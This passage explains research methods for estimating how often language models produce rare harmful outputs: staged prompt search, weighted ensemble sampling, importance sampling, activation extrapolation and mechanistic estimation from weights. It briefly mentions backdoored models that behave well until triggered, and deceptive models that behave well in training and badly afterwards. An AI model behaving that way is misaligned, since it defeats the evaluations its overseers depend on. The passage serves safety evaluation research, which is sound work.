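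The choice of auxiliary model can also greatly change the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token reply was 30.5% when the model's own embeddings shaped the prompts and 1.8% when a small Qwen model's embeddings shaped them. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations of prompts. Developers can compare models on the same prompts by using the same auxiliary model for each. Estimates for ten open models compared this way ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

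The researchers checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four cases, and the estimates agreed within the margin of error. The researchers make no claims about RareTrap's accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

RareTrap also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Reply length is ideal because a prompt that produces 900 tokens is a useful step towards one that produces 20,000. But if a backdoored model behaves perfectly without the trigger, the search has no intermediate cases to guide it.

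Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also work in stages, but they fix the prompt and follow many replies as the model writes them. Suppose the model has started 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to become harmful. The method might replace these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the other 98 replies, which then share the total weight of 0.98. The model continues all 100, and the copies diverge. After several rounds, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to that prompt is the total weight of the replies that are harmful.

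Every token comes from the original model, so the method doesn't need a less safe one. To decide which partial replies to copy, the researchers first group them by applying k-means to the model's activations. Once there is enough text to judge, they use a harmfulness score.

They compared this with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 replies per estimate. Their own average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those from importance sampling by 31% to 129%. But the comparison probably understates how well importance sampling can work. For one request, the supposedly less safe model gave harmful replies less often than the original model, 2.3% of the time compared with 2.6%. The true probabilities were also between 0.25% and 4%, which is not especially rare.

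In a test with a much rarer event, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The average estimate over 40 runs of the best version of the staged method was within 1% of this figure. However, individual estimates were typically off by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

### Estimates from a network's internals

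The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without finding an example of it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives three reasons to estimate such probabilities. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it did in training, the inputs may change so that rare failures become common, and a deceptive model might behave well during training and badly afterwards.

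*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction for the next one. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were short strings of randomly chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. These probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

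One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searched for inputs that produce the target token and corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. The other, *activation extrapolation*, fitted a distribution to the network's activations or output scores and used it to calculate how often they would produce the token.

The better version of activation extrapolation splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations. If each part is extreme for one input in 1,000 and the token appears only when both are, the method estimates a probability of one in a million, even if no real input produced the token. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still tend to be extreme together, in which case the true probability is higher.

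Importance sampling did best in this comparison, and activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling. ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when its search finds no example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

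The ranking also depends on how researchers score the estimates. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1 .$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

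*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities. The paper also tested a staged search through artificial activations. When the penalty treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged search did best for two of the three models and was level with activation extrapolation for the third. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates, activation extrapolation did better than the staged search because it tended to overestimate.

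Both of these methods start from the network's activations on sampled inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead calculate an estimate from the weights without running the network, an approach ARC calls *mechanistic estimation*. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to each sum. The weights are random, and the inputs follow independent bell curves.

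The calculation is easy for a single neuron. Suppose it computes $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with variance $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so we can work out from the weights alone that it exceeds 3 with a probability of 0.13%. In later layers, the activations no longer follow exact bell curves, so the researchers track means, correlations and a limited number of corrections layer by layer.

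On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of this method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was particularly large for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. For probabilities this small, ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would be less accurate than guessing zero.

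These networks are very far from frontier models. They are untrained, have about 330,000 weights, and take inputs that follow a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for the messages people send to chatbots. Even for random networks, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers instead of four.

Training is the biggest obstacle. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make complicated relationships between activations important, and the current method ignores them. ARC hopes to track the relationships that matter by updating the estimate after each training step, but has not yet made this work. If ARC succeeded, developers could train a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous behaviour, even one that had never occurred.

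### Defining the behaviour beforehand

All these methods require a test for whether an output shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues looked for a harmful sentence or key term, Angell and colleagues used a grader's verdict, and Wu and Hilton looked for a single token. Clustering conversations requires no such test, so it can reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to define.

False alarms matter as much here as in monitoring. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimate for a one-in-a-million behaviour will be about 100 times too high, and taking more samples won't correct it.

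Definitions also change as people discover new kinds of harm. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could reuse old samples after broadening the definition of a toxic story, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Their staged method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates that were 58% to 61% too low because their samples contained too few of the newly included stories. The staged method would have less of an advantage if the new definition covered an unrelated harm. Its estimates would still be correct on average, but it would have copied partial replies that seemed likely to meet the old definition, and few of those would be relevant to the new one.
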